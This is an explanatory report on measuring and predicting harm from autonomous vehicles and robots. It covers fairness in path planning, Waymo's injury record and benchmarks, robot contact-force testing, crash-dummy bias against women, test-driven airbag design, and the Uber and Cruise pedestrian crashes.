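Norcross claims that most people think one death is worse than any number of headaches. They also think a one-in-a-million risk of death to each of five million people is worse than one death, since about five of them would be expected to die. But people drive to buy headache tablets, and if the drive carries that same one-in-a-million risk, they seem to consider the headache worse than the risk. These judgements form a circle, so they can't all be right.

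People who believe that harms add up can avoid the circular ranking by accepting that enough headaches are together worse than one death. If it is reasonable for each of five million people to drive to buy tablets for a headache, it is hard to object to the predictable total of five million relieved headaches and about five deaths.

The opposing view compares people one at a time. A person with a headache has a far weaker complaint than a person who dies, and no one experiences five million headaches. On this view, the example of driving to buy tablets proves little, because each driver accepts a risk to relieve their own headache, which differs from letting one person die to relieve the headaches of others.

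The one-at-a-time view has trouble with ordinary traffic, in which people impose small risks of death on others for convenience. If no amount of convenience could outweigh a death, driving for convenience could never be justified. Defenders of the view can reply that we should compare the risk each person faces, not the eventual death. A tiny risk from a passing car may be grounds for a weaker complaint than losing the use of the road, especially if the person at risk also benefits from traffic. This reply is much less convincing when the same person bears the risk repeatedly.

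Beckers and colleagues think that the judgements do not form a circle. People treat the familiar one-in-a-million risk of driving as almost zero, but they give a lot of weight to an unfamiliar risk of the same size, such as the poison gas in one of Norcross's scenarios. This may explain why the judgements seem consistent to the people who make them, but a planner still needs to know which weight is right.

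Public opinion is also unclear, even about saving more lives. Paulo and Kirchmair's 2025 book reported that 81.6% of participants in one survey wanted a car to save as many people as possible, even when they could choose equal treatment. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, checked the survey's data and found that the figures appear to be reversed, with 81.6% choosing equal treatment and only 17.9% choosing to save more lives.

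### Accurate curves and equal treatment

A more accurate injury curve can make a planner less fair. Suppose a car must pass between two cyclists, only one of whom wears a helmet. In this invented example, a collision has a 40% chance of seriously injuring the rider with the helmet and a 50% chance for the other rider. All figures in the table are per million passes.

| Car's position | Collisions, helmet | Collisions, no helmet | Serious injuries, helmet | Serious injuries, no helmet | Total injuries |
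|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closer to the helmet | 15 | 5 | 6 | 2.5 | 8.5 |
| Midway | 10 | 10 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Closer to the bare head | 5 | 15 | 2 | 7.5 | 9.5 |

When a car passes between two riders and only one wears a helmet, a planner that minimises total harm drives closer to the rider with the helmet, who then has more than twice the other rider's risk. If neither wore a helmet, the car would drive midway between them. Wearing the helmet therefore raises the rider's risk from 5 to 6 in a million.

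An equality term can prevent this. With the survey weights for the average and equality rules, the car stays midway between the two riders. To make their risks exactly equal, it would have to drive slightly closer to the rider with the helmet, who would then have 11.1 collisions per million, compared with 8.9 for the other rider.

Another solution is to use one curve for all cyclists, as the Munich planner does. The car then has no reason to drive closer to either rider. In this example, staying midway causes 0.5 more serious injuries per million passes than the minimum, an increase of about 6%. Someone has to decide whether equal treatment justifies that increase.

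Age raises a similar problem, because older pedestrians are more easily hurt at the same speed. A planner with an accurate injury-risk curve for each age would steer away from older people and towards younger ones. With a single curve, it would treat them alike but underestimate the risk to older people. Shared robot pain limits set for a mostly male workforce also protect some people less than others.

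The *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving Report*, issued in June 2017 by a commission that Germany's transport minister appointed, rules out any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution when an accident is unavoidable, according to a summary by the Australian transport research centre iMOVE. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving also forbids weighting human lives by personal characteristics, as Hölzer explains.

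In 2020, the European Commission's expert group instead recommended that driverless cars help to correct inequalities in vulnerability among road users, according to Geisslinger. An EU law of August 2022 prohibits weighting by personal characteristics when a risk to human life is unavoidable. It also prohibits putting the protection of people inside a fully automated vehicle ahead of the protection of people outside it.

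The German rule and the EU recommendation can conflict. Giving a frail pedestrian more room helps to correct an inequality, but it may also mean distinguishing people by their physical constitution. To address this, Geisslinger distinguishes only between people in vehicles and people outside them. A designer could also make the car slow down near a care home. This protects frail people without moving the danger to another pedestrian, though it makes the passengers' trip longer.

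The German rule, as iMOVE summarises it, lists age, gender and physical constitution, so it doesn't clearly cover helmets. The objection to steering towards people who wear helmets is that it punishes them for taking precautions.

Geisslinger reports that, under the German commission's rules, a car must not sacrifice innocent people to save others, but its software may minimise casualties if this lowers every road user's risk to the same extent. On a single occasion, path B fails this test because it raises person 1's risk. Over many trips, though, different people will be in person 1's position. If everyone is equally likely to be in each position, always choosing path B lowers everyone's risk from 0.0100 to 0.0087. The extra risk from steering towards riders with helmets doesn't even out in this way, because the same riders bear it every time.

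A car can avoid many of these choices by braking instead of swerving. Under a UN regulation for automated lane-keeping systems, a car may swerve to avoid a crash only if this is at least as safe for everyone as braking. It must also not hit anyone else or force another vehicle to brake unmanageably hard. Hölzer, who works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz but wrote the article as a doctoral student, concludes that braking should be the default. However, this default doesn't determine how much room a car should leave each cyclist in ordinary driving.

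Leaving personal features out of the planner doesn't guarantee equal treatment either. Hölzer points out that sensors detect small people, such as children, less reliably, and that the data used to train a car's software may contain too few examples of some groups. A planner that doesn't use age could still put children at greater risk. To check, testers would have to compare results for children and adults, which requires the age data that the planner leaves out.

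## Checking predicted harm against recorded injuries

To check harm estimates, a developer has to add up the predicted chances of injury over many trips and compare the total with the number of injuries people actually suffered. One trip isn't enough. If a planner calculates a 1 in 2,000 chance of seriously injuring a cyclist while overtaking, and the cyclist is unharmed, the true chance could still be ten times higher. The trips should come from the machine's real use, and each grade of severity needs its own comparison.

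A matching total can hide errors, as in these invented results for a harm model:

| Predicted chance of serious injury | Crashes | Serious injuries predicted | Serious injuries recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 4,000 | 8 | 21 |
| 1% to 10% | 500 | 20 | 19 |
| Above 10% | 40 | 12 | 4 |
| Total | 4,540 | 40 | 44 |

The predicted and recorded totals of serious injuries differ by no more than chance would explain. But the crashes the model rated mildest caused more than twice as many serious injuries as predicted, while the most violent ones caused a third as many as predicted. A planner using this model would accept light collisions too readily in order to avoid violent ones.

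Predicted collision probabilities need the same check. If a planner's collision probabilities were all twice the true values and its injury probabilities were all half, its expected harm would still be right, but correcting only one of the errors would make it wrong. Road records also cover only the paths the car took. A planner that wrongly rates a safe path as dangerous will avoid it, so its developer needs simulations or track tests to find the mistake.

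### Waymo's injury record

The largest public record comes from Waymo, whose cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company publishes its crashes and mileage, so outsiders can check whether its cars injure people less often than human drivers do. They cannot check how accurately its software predicts harm, because the company does not publish those predictions.

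The table gives Waymo's crash rates and its benchmark for human drivers. The crash counts are calculated from the company's percentages.

| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Waymo crashes | Crashes expected at the human rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 | 82% |
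| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 | 95% |

These figures include injuries to anyone in the crash, inside or outside the Waymo car, regardless of fault. Cyclists were injured in 9 crashes, compared with 65 expected at the rate for human drivers, and pedestrians in 7, compared with 93 expected.

The 95% reduction in serious injuries is based on only three crashes, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 85% to 99%. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report confirms it, and marks the crash as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. Three more serious crashes would lower the reduction to 90%. The serious-injury category also depends on a police officer's judgement that an injury was incapacitating, so it isn't the same as MAIS3+.

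Some of Waymo's cars carry nobody, so their crashes can injure fewer people. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag deployments fell by about as much as injuries. Deployments in the Waymo car fell by 95%, more than the reduction for all vehicles, which shows that people in other vehicles have gained less protection than Waymo's passengers.

Waymo also estimates delta-v for its collisions from sensor data. In 41% of the collisions it had to report, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mile per hour. A researcher who had the delta-v of each crash could use a curve such as the Munich one to predict injuries, then compare them with the recorded ones. That would test the harm model directly, without a human benchmark.

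### What the human benchmark assumes

Waymo takes its benchmark from police records and traffic counts in the counties where it operates. The benchmark covers only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways. Waymo then makes two adjustments.

One adjustment accounts for crashes that nobody reported to the police. NHTSA estimates that these make up 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the benchmark for any injury by almost half. Without this adjustment, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't adjust the benchmarks for airbags and serious injuries, which probably biases those comparisons slightly against its cars.

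The other adjustment is for where the cars drive. Suppose human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles in a city's centre and 2 in its suburbs. If they drive 20% of their miles in the centre, their average is 2.8. A robotaxi fleet that drives 70% of its miles in the centre should be compared with a benchmark of 4.8. Crash rates are also higher late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for the time of day because the traffic counts are annual averages.

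A reported reduction in injuries can depend more on the human benchmark than on the cars' own injury rate. Waymo's injury rate is 0.67 per million miles in San Francisco and 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human benchmarks are 6.71 and 2.49. Waymo therefore reports a 90% reduction in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles. With the Los Angeles benchmark, the San Francisco reduction would be 73%.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund, compared crash rates over about 50 million Waymo miles. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68%, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. Of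 these three cities, San Francisco has the smallest reduction in the IIHS study but the largest in Waymo's injury figures.

Both results could be right, because a car can prevent injuries without preventing as many minor crashes. Differences in police reporting may also contribute. If San Francisco's police record fewer minor crashes than other forces do, human drivers there will look safer than they are.

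Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, objects that crash data on driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. One difficulty is that a crash rate can count either crashes or crashed vehicles. In 2022, US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Waymo's rate counts its crashed vehicles, so comparing it with the 1.9 figure would make its cars look almost twice as dangerous as they should.

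*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids relying on mileage by comparing the mix of crash types for driverless cars and human drivers. If driverless cars are especially good at avoiding one type of crash, that type should make up a smaller share of their crashes. The paper's results point the same way as Waymo's. In Waymo's figures, collisions between vehicles at intersections make up 39% of the injury crashes expected of human drivers but 8% of Waymo's. The share of rear-end collisions rises from 17% to 48%, although their number falls by about half. This method can't show how often the cars crash, since a fleet with twice as many crashes of every type would have the same mix.

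Comparing with all human drivers also sets a fairly low standard, because they include drunk drivers and people driving old cars. Insurance claims allow a stricter test. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study in which Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars. The insurer Swiss Re led the study with Waymo, so it isn't independent.

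### Why deaths are hard to test

Waymo doesn't test deaths separately because it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. It includes deaths in the category of serious injury or worse.

The difficulty follows from how rare deaths are. If a fleet causes deaths at a rate of *λ* per mile, the chance of seeing none in *n* miles is

$$P(0) = e^{-\lambda n}$$

Researchers usually rule out a rate if it would have produced so clean a record less than 5% of the time. Setting *P*(0) to 0.05 gives *λn* = 3.0, so the highest rate they can't rule out is

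$$\lambda_{\max} = \frac{3}{n}$$

If a fleet drives n miles without a death, the 95% upper bound on its death rate is about 3/n. US traffic has killed about 1.1 to 1.4 people per 100 million miles since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). At a rate of 1.2, a fleet would need 250 million miles without a death (3 divided by 1.2 per 100 million) to show that it is no worse than human drivers, and 1.25 billion to show that it is at least 80% safer. A single death raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, so showing that the fleet is no worse than human drivers would take almost 400 million miles.

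Waymo's vehicles have driven more than 250 million miles, but the national death rate is a poor benchmark for them because it includes freeways and country roads, and counts people killed instead of vehicles in fatal crashes. A fair test would use the rate of fatal crashes on the kinds of city street where Waymo drives, and the number of miles needed would depend on that rate.

The same mathematics shows how little a zero can mean over a short distance. Waymo announced that its cars had caused no serious or fatal injuries in Atlanta, where human drivers would have had about 1.2 such crashes, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026). A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had a 30% chance of the same record. By the end of June, Waymo was reporting a 100% reduction in serious injury crashes in three areas, but the evidence behind each was very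 different:

| Area | Miles driven | Serious crashes expected at the human rate | Chance of none at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 1.9 | 15% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 3.6 | 3% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 10.1 | about 1 in 20,000 |

Software updates make the problem harder, because a new version may drive differently. Waymo combines the results of all its versions. It now drives more than 4 million miles a week, so a version in use for ten weeks would cover about 40 million. Human drivers would have about 8 serious injury crashes over that distance, compared with 0.4 at Waymo's past rate. If the new version tripled Waymo's rate, there would still be about a one in four chance of seeing no such crashes over that distance.

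Researchers therefore use less severe outcomes as stand-ins for deaths. Waymo's 183 injury crashes are enough to put the reduction in injury crashes between about 79% and 85%. But researchers can infer a similar reduction in deaths only if they assume that the share of injury crashes that are fatal stays about the same.

That assumption can fail. Suppose human drivers have 1,000 injury crashes over some distance, 10 of them fatal. A driverless fleet might have 200 over the same distance, 80% fewer, but still have 10 fatal ones.

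Waymo's record so far suggests the opposite. An early comparison over 7.1 million miles, cited in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found 55% fewer police-reported crashes and 80% fewer injury crashes, and the latest figures show 95% fewer serious injury crashes. Fewer deaths are also plausible because replacing the human driver removes drunk driving, distraction and deliberate speeding. But the comparison excludes freeways, where crashes happen at higher speeds, so it provides little evidence about deaths there.

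Simulation is another substitute for recorded injuries. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are useful evidence about the kinds of fatal crashes people cause, but they can't reveal a new kind that only a driverless car would cause.

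### Measuring force on the finished robot

Engineers can check a robot arm's predicted force before anyone works beside it. ISO/PAS 5672 (ISO, 2023) describes how to measure contact forces and pressures and analyse the results, and specifies the characteristics of the measuring devices.

An inspector puts the device where the robot might strike or trap someone and runs the robot's normal program. The device records the force and the pressure across the surface during contact. The inspector compares the brief first peak with the impact limits, then compares any remaining force with the clamping limits.

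Testing the robot catches errors that a calculation would miss, such as a wrong reflected mass or a stopping time longer than the one listed in its manual. But the inspector has to test the right places. The ISO specification doesn't include a method for identifying contact hazards, so a pinch point that nobody noticed will go unmeasured. Friction and shearing are also outside its scope.

Devices can give different readings because the specification doesn't require a particular design. In the contact model behind the ISO speed limits, a device that is 10% too stiff for the body part it imitates gives a reading about 5% too high, and testing at a point where the arm moves 10% faster raises the reading by 10%. If readings could be up to 10% too low, an inspector would need a reading of 126 N or less to be confident that a robot met a limit of 140 N.

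The way the inspector mounts the device can have a much larger effect. A device bolted to a bench behaves like a trapped hand. In the contact model, a 10 kg robot moving at 0.68 metres per second would press on the bolted device with about 590 N, compared with 140 N on a free hand. Several teams would have to measure the same robot with their own equipment to learn how much testers differ in practice.

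A force test shows whether the robot stays within the limit, but it doesn't record injuries. The evidence that the limit protects people comes from the volunteer and tissue tests. Checking whether the limit protects people in real use would require records of contacts, near misses and injuries, along with the hours people spend near the robot.

### The lawsuit against Figure AI

The lack of such records is one of the complaints in a lawsuit against Figure AI, a Californian company that builds humanoid robots. Robert Gruendel, its former head of product safety, sued on 21 November 2025 in the federal court for the Northern District of California, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He alleges that the company fired him days after he raised safety concerns with its executives.

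The complaint describes impact tests that Gruendel ran on the Figure 02 robot in July 2025. According to Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots*, it alleges that the robot moved at "super-human speed" and produced forces "twenty times higher than the threshold of pain". Gruendel estimated that these forces were more than twice what is needed to fracture an adult skull. The complaint also alleges that a malfunctioning robot punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee and leaving a quarter-inch-deep gash in the steel door.

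"Twenty times" the pain threshold could mean very different forces, because thresholds vary between people. On the Fraunhofer curve for a blunt blow to the forehead, it would be 1,800 N for the median person and about 2,900 N at the 75th percentile. To judge the claim, we would need to know the force in newtons, the shape of the part that struck and the body part that the measuring device represented. The skull estimate adds more uncertainty because it infers a fracture from a measured force.

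Figure denies the allegations. A spokesperson told CNBC that the company had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and would discredit the "falsehoods" in court. No ruling, settlement or trial date appears to have been publicly reported as of early December 2026, so the claims remain untested.

According to the complaint, Figure had no formal system for reporting incidents when Gruendel joined, and later had no way to track near misses. Landymore writes in *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs* that Gruendel set up an anonymous survey for reporting injuries and near misses, but some employees came to him directly. A survey like this can reveal hazards, but it can't give an injury rate unless someone also records how long people work near the robots.

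The same model had just completed an 11-month deployment at a BMW plant. Even with good records, a short trial would prove little. If a robot worked near people for 2,000 hours without injuring anyone, the formula for rare deaths would rule out only injury rates above about one per 670 hours.

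## How the measure comes apart from the harm

A robot or car can meet its target on a harm measure while people still get hurt. This has happened in four ways. Some measures leave out a way people get injured. Others are based on tests that leave out many of the people at risk. Engineers can also improve a test result without making anyone safer outside the test. And software can enter a situation where meeting its target has little to do with preventing injury.

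### Injuries the measure can't register

The Head Injury Criterion uses only the acceleration of the head's centre of mass, so a head that spun around that point would score zero, however fast it turned, even though such a spin can be very dangerous. In 1943, the Oxford physicist A. H. S. Holbourn argued that brain tissue, rather like jelly, is hard to compress but easy to shear. When a blow twists the head, the skull turns before the brain does, and the tissue stretches.

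In 2013, Erik Takhounts and colleagues at NHTSA proposed the Brain Injury Criterion (BrIC) to measure this danger:

$$\mathrm{BrIC} = \sqrt{\left(\frac{\omega_x}{66.25}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\omega_y}{56.45}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\omega_z}{42.87}\right)^2}$$

The three values of *ω* are the head's highest rotational speeds, in radians per second, as it tilts sideways (*x*), nods (*y*) and turns left or right (*z*). Turning has the smallest divisor, so it counts the most. A head that nods at 40 radians per second and turns at 30 scores about 1. On the developers' curves, that score means roughly a 50% chance of a severe brain injury.

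BrIC leaves out how long the rotation lasts. DAMAGE, a later measure that Lee Gabler and colleagues published in 2019, accounts for duration by treating the brain as masses on springs and dampers. The score depends on how far the masses move under the head's recorded rotation. Both measures rely on computer models of the brain to estimate how much its tissue stretches, so they share any errors in those models. Still, regulators have begun to use them. The current UN regulation for motorcycle helmets includes an angled impact with a BrIC limit of 0.78.

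For robots, clamping is a more serious omission. In a simulated blow to a free head at 2 metres per second, the 14 kg arm that Haddadin and colleagues tested scored 28.8, far below the US car limit of 700. In a simple spring model, the score rises with speed to the power 2.5, so at 1 metre per second it would be about 5. But in the group's worst-case simulations of a clamped head, a heavy robot moving at 0.5 to 1 metre per second could break every facial and skull bone they modelled except the forehead.

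The score is also nearly the same for a heavy robot and a very heavy one, because a free head moves away from either. A trapped head cannot move away, so the heavier robot exerts much more force on it. In simulated impacts at 2 metres per second, the force on a trapped upper jaw was 5.1 kilonewtons for a 235 kg robot and 23.6 kilonewtons for a 2,350 kg one, both far above the roughly 0.66 kilonewtons that breaks the jaw.

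Even a light, slow robot arm can be dangerous when it is almost straight, because its motors can then push very hard along its length, as a person's leg can when the knee is nearly straight. Haddadin and colleagues calculated that a light arm straightening against a trapped head could break the upper jaw in about the last 27 cm of its reach. The head would barely accelerate, so the criterion could not reflect the danger.

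Some head scores were low despite high contact forces, so the group used contact force as the measure for fractures and made the arm retreat when it detected a collision. For the nearly straight arm, they calculated that detecting contact at 10% of the motors' maximum torque would shrink the dangerous zone from 27 cm to about 2 cm. In a fuller simulation with a 2% threshold, the arm retreated before the force could break the jaw.

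Force is also an incomplete measure, because it doesn't show how concentrated the load is. *Designing Optimally Safe Robot Surface Properties for Minimizing the Stress Characteristics*, by Park, Haddadin and colleagues, compares two modelled blows to the forehead at the same mass and speed, one with an impactor of 30 mm radius and the other with one of 8 mm. The forces at fracture were almost equal, at 4.3 and 4.1 kilonewtons, but the smaller impactor produced about twice the stress on the scalp, 27.0 megapascals instead of 13.6.

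The researchers use this model to choose padding that is soft and thick enough to prevent bruises and cuts. They checked the forces it predicts against cadaver tests, which support its force predictions more than its predictions about skin. The stress formula also doesn't apply to sharp contact, so for a blade or the edge of a metal sheet, engineers still need tissue tests like those Kirschner's group ran.

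### People the tests left out

The standard frontal crash dummy, the Hybrid III, descends from dummies that the US Air Force used to test ejection seats and parachutes when few women flew. Jermakian (2022), in *Improving safety for women requires more than a female crash test dummy*, explains that the main version represents an average man of several decades ago and weighs about as much as an average woman does today. A smaller version represents a woman at the 5th percentile for size, but apart from its female pelvis, it is based largely on the male dummy.

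*Automobile injury trends in the contemporary fleet* (Forman, Poplin and colleagues, 2019) covers more than 31,000 people who wore seat belts in US frontal crashes from 1998 to 2015, with nearly equal numbers of women and men. Women had 73% higher odds of serious injury than men, according to the University of Virginia's report on the work (Samarrai, 2019, *Study*). The comparison controlled for delta-v, age, height, body mass index and the age of the car.

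If 2% of men in some type of crash were seriously injured, 73% higher odds would mean about 3.4% of women.

IIHS, the insurance institute that employs Jermakian, replied that delta-v doesn't capture every difference between crashes. According to its *Vehicle choice, crash differences help explain greater injury risks for women* (2021), more than 20% of the men had crashed in pickups, compared with less than 5% of the women. Men also tended to drive heavier vehicles within each class. When one car hits the side or back of another, men are more likely to be driving the striking car, whose driver is usually safer.

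Brumbelow and Jermakian (2021), in *Injury risks and crashworthiness benefits for females and males*, compared women and men in similar frontal crashes. They included only crashes in which an airbag deployed and any other vehicle was similar in size or weight, or differed in a way that would have mattered little. Women's odds of a moderate or worse injury were still 2.23 times men's. For serious injuries outside the arms and legs, the odds were almost equal, with a ratio of 0.98.

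This is good evidence that vehicles and crash types explain much of the gap, but it doesn't show that women and men face equal risk of serious injury. The 95% confidence interval around 0.98 runs from 0.56 to 1.7, so women's odds could be anywhere from 44% lower than men's to 70% higher. The ratio also leaves out serious leg injuries. The institute estimated that women's risk of those was about 70% higher, though that result was not statistically significant.

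The two studies also suit different purposes. An engineer designing a seat belt needs to know how women's and men's bodies respond differently to the same crash. A planner predicting harm to the driver of a small, light car needs that driver's actual risk, even if the car causes most of it.

A newer NHTSA study partly supports both sides. It found that women had a 46% higher risk than men of moderate or worse injury in frontal crashes, and a 128% higher risk for the foot and ankle. Most differences in serious injury were not statistically significant, according to NHTSA's *Progress with THOR-05F, WorldSID-05F, and Female Crash Safety Research* (2026). The gap in the risk of death has narrowed in newer vehicles. In similar crashes, women's risk was about 18% higher than men's for model years 1960 to 2009, 6.3% higher for 2010 to 2020, and 2.9% higher for 2015 to 2020.

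*Female vs. male relative fatality risk in fatal motor vehicle crashes* reports a larger gap, about 20% for people aged 20 to 40. However, it sorts the data by the year of the crash, so its figures for 2010 to 2020 include many older cars. For belted 25-year-old drivers in that period, the estimated gap was 4.7%, and the confidence interval includes zero.

The most prominent fix is a new dummy, the THOR-05F, whose shape and responses come from data on women. NHTSA released the design in November 2025. *NHTSA’s THOR-05F Development Update* (Hutter, Moorhouse and colleagues, 2026) scores how closely the new dummy and the older small female dummy match the responses of human bodies. A lower score is better, and the target is below 2.

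| Body region | THOR-05F | Older small female dummy |
|---|---|---|
| Head | 1.05 | 1.77 |
| Neck | 1.11 | 2.08 |
| Chest | 1.50 | 4.25 |
| Abdomen | 1.69 | 3.36 |
| Legs | 1.22 | 2.35 |

An earlier version's ribs bent and it lost data in a severe rear-seat test. The redesigned version survived that test, and its readings varied by less than 10% across 570 tests at four laboratories.

But NHTSA hasn't finished the injury criteria that would convert the dummy's readings into chances of injury. Without them, a tester can measure how far the chest compresses but can't say how many women would break a rib. Some of the basic data are very recent. The existing criteria for pelvic fractures caused by lap belts covered only men, so Hanggi, Kong and colleagues (2025) tested when a belt fractures a woman's pelvis in *Female and Combined Male–Female Injury Risk Functions for the Anterior Pelvis*.

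Car makers can already buy the female crash test dummy, but the U.S. Department of Transportation must publish a final rule before the dummy can be added to the federal standards. NBC News' *Federal government to require car companies to use female crash test dummies* reports that new-car testing isn't expected to include it until 2027 or 2028.

The THOR-05F also represents a very small woman, so the average woman has no frontal dummy. *Average female and male dummy responses in rear impact tests* (Svensson, 2026) compared an average female and an average male dummy in two car seats that had protected women and men differently in real crashes. In rear impacts at 16 km/h, the dummies moved in noticeably different ways, and results from one could not substitute for results from the other.

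Jermakian doubts that a female dummy alone will solve the problem of leg and foot injuries, because researchers don't yet understand how those injuries happen. She favours adding computer simulations, which can cover far more body types than laboratory tests can. Car design does seem to matter, though. *Cars are more dangerous for women than men* (Jervis, 2026) reports on a study in which cars protected women less well than men, except for Volvos. If that result holds up, other carmakers could close some of the gap too.

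### Designing to the test

In the 1990s, US car makers had to show that their airbags could protect an unbelted dummy of average male size when a car hit a rigid wall at 30 mph. They designed the airbags around readings from the dummy's head, chest and legs. An unbelted man flies forward almost as soon as the car starts to slow, so the bag had to fill within about a twentieth of a second. Some bags burst out at up to 200 mph.

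At 30 mph, a 78 kg man has about 7.0 kilojoules of kinetic energy and a 23 kg child about 2.1. At 10 mph, the child has only 0.23. The airbags inflated with the same force for a child in a minor crash as for a man in a severe one, and anyone very close to the bag took the force of the inflation. This included short drivers, who sat near the steering wheel, and infants in rear-facing seats, whose heads were near the dashboard.

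NHTSA's investigators found that inflating frontal airbags killed more than 290 people from 1990 to 2008 in low-speed crashes they should easily have survived. Most of the victims were passengers, and more than 90% of those passengers were children or infants. More than 80% of all the victims were unbelted or improperly restrained.

NHTSA changed the test in 1997 so that carmakers could fit less powerful air bags. Its 2000 rule added tests with dummies representing a small woman and children, and reduced the top speed of the unbelted test to 25 mph. Carmakers responded with sensors that weaken the air bag or switch it off. Nearly 90% of the deaths caused by air bags were in vehicles made before the 1998 model year.

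The old test was useful. NHTSA estimates that frontal airbags had saved more than 50,000 lives by 2017. But the people they saved were mostly adults and the people they killed were mostly children, so researchers could not have found the fault by looking only at total deaths.

Car makers also responded to the driver-side small-overlap test, which the insurance institute introduced in 2012. In this test, a quarter of the car's front strikes a rigid barrier at 40 mph. Many makers strengthened their cars and earned good ratings. In 2016, the institute ran the same crash on the passenger side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings. Only the Hyundai Tucson would have earned a good rating on that side. Three others would have been rated acceptable, two marginal and one poor.

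The Toyota RAV4 was the one rated poor. The barrier pushed about 33 cm further into its cabin than in the driver-side test, and the passenger door opened.

Makers may not have been trying to cheat, since every car has a driver and the institute had encouraged them to strengthen the driver's side first if that was quicker. But a passenger could not have known from the good rating that it covered only the driver's seat. The institute began rating passenger-side protection in 2017, which gave makers a reason to strengthen both sides.

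Crashing the other side of a car is a particularly fair check of whether the manufacturer designed it to pass the test, because the side shouldn't matter to a well-designed car and the difficulty stays the same. Failing a harder test is weaker evidence. Carter (2026), in *2026 Cadillac CT5 Spectacularly Fails IIHS Updated Side Impact Crash Test*, reports that the driver dummy's head underwent more than twice 80 *g*, the acceleration above which brain injury becomes likely. The updated test uses a heavier and faster barrier than the old one, so the result shows that the car protects its driver badly in such a crash, but not whether Cadillac designed it to pass the older test.

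### Situations the software wasn't built for

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software repeatedly changed its classification of her, from a vehicle to a bicycle to an unknown object, and each time it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it couldn't predict that she was crossing. It also didn't allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

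The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then waited one second before responding. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard or swerve. The delay was meant to give the software time to check the hazard and the human operator a chance to take over.

After the delay, full braking could no longer prevent the crash. Uber had programmed the car to brake hard only if that would avoid a collision completely, so it sounded an alert and began to slow gently. It hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h).

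A rough calculation shows what the delay cost. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was travelling at 19.2 metres per second and was about 22 metres from the point of impact. The software's maximum braking was 7 metres per second squared. If the brakes had acted immediately, the impact speed would have been

$$v = \sqrt{19.2^2 - 2\times 7\times 22} \approx 7.8 \text{ m/s}$$

or about 28 km/h. On Rosén and Sander's German curve, the risk of death is about 22% at 63 km/h and about 1% at 28 km/h. Real brakes take a moment to reach full strength, so the true benefit would have been smaller. But a cost based on expected harm would still have favoured braking, whereas a rule that asked only whether the crash was avoidable gave no credit for making it milder.

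Uber's delay was meant to keep driving smooth, with few false alarms. That is a reasonable aim in ordinary traffic, since needless hard braking can cause a rear-end collision. False alarms are also much easier to measure than missed emergencies, because a test driver feels every false alarm, while real emergencies are rare. It is therefore easy to keep reducing false alarms without noticing an increase in missed emergencies.

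The board concluded that the probable cause was the operator looking at her phone instead of the road. It also blamed Uber's poor assessment of safety risks and poor oversight of its operators. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving. When Volvo simulated the crash with that system on, the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 versions and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Uber later removed the one-second delay, allowed for people crossing anywhere and made the car brake to reduce the severity of crashes it couldn't avoid.

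On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard but struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, moving about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph with the woman beneath it.

Cruise commissioned a report from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which hired the engineering firm Exponent to examine the car's data. Exponent found that the software had misclassified the crash as a side impact. After a minor side impact, the car was supposed to clear the lane so that it wouldn't block traffic or be hit again. One of its side cameras had the pedestrian's feet and lower legs in view the whole time, but the software didn't recognise them as a person. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known they had hit something and would have stopped to investigate.

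The manoeuvre was meant to reduce the risk from a stopped car in a traffic lane, and leaving the lane usually does. With a person under the car, the same movement caused the injury. Delta-v would not have captured the danger either, since dragging someone at low speed can cause severe injuries without any large, sudden change in velocity. A harm model with only crash curves would have needed a separate rule for people trapped under the car.

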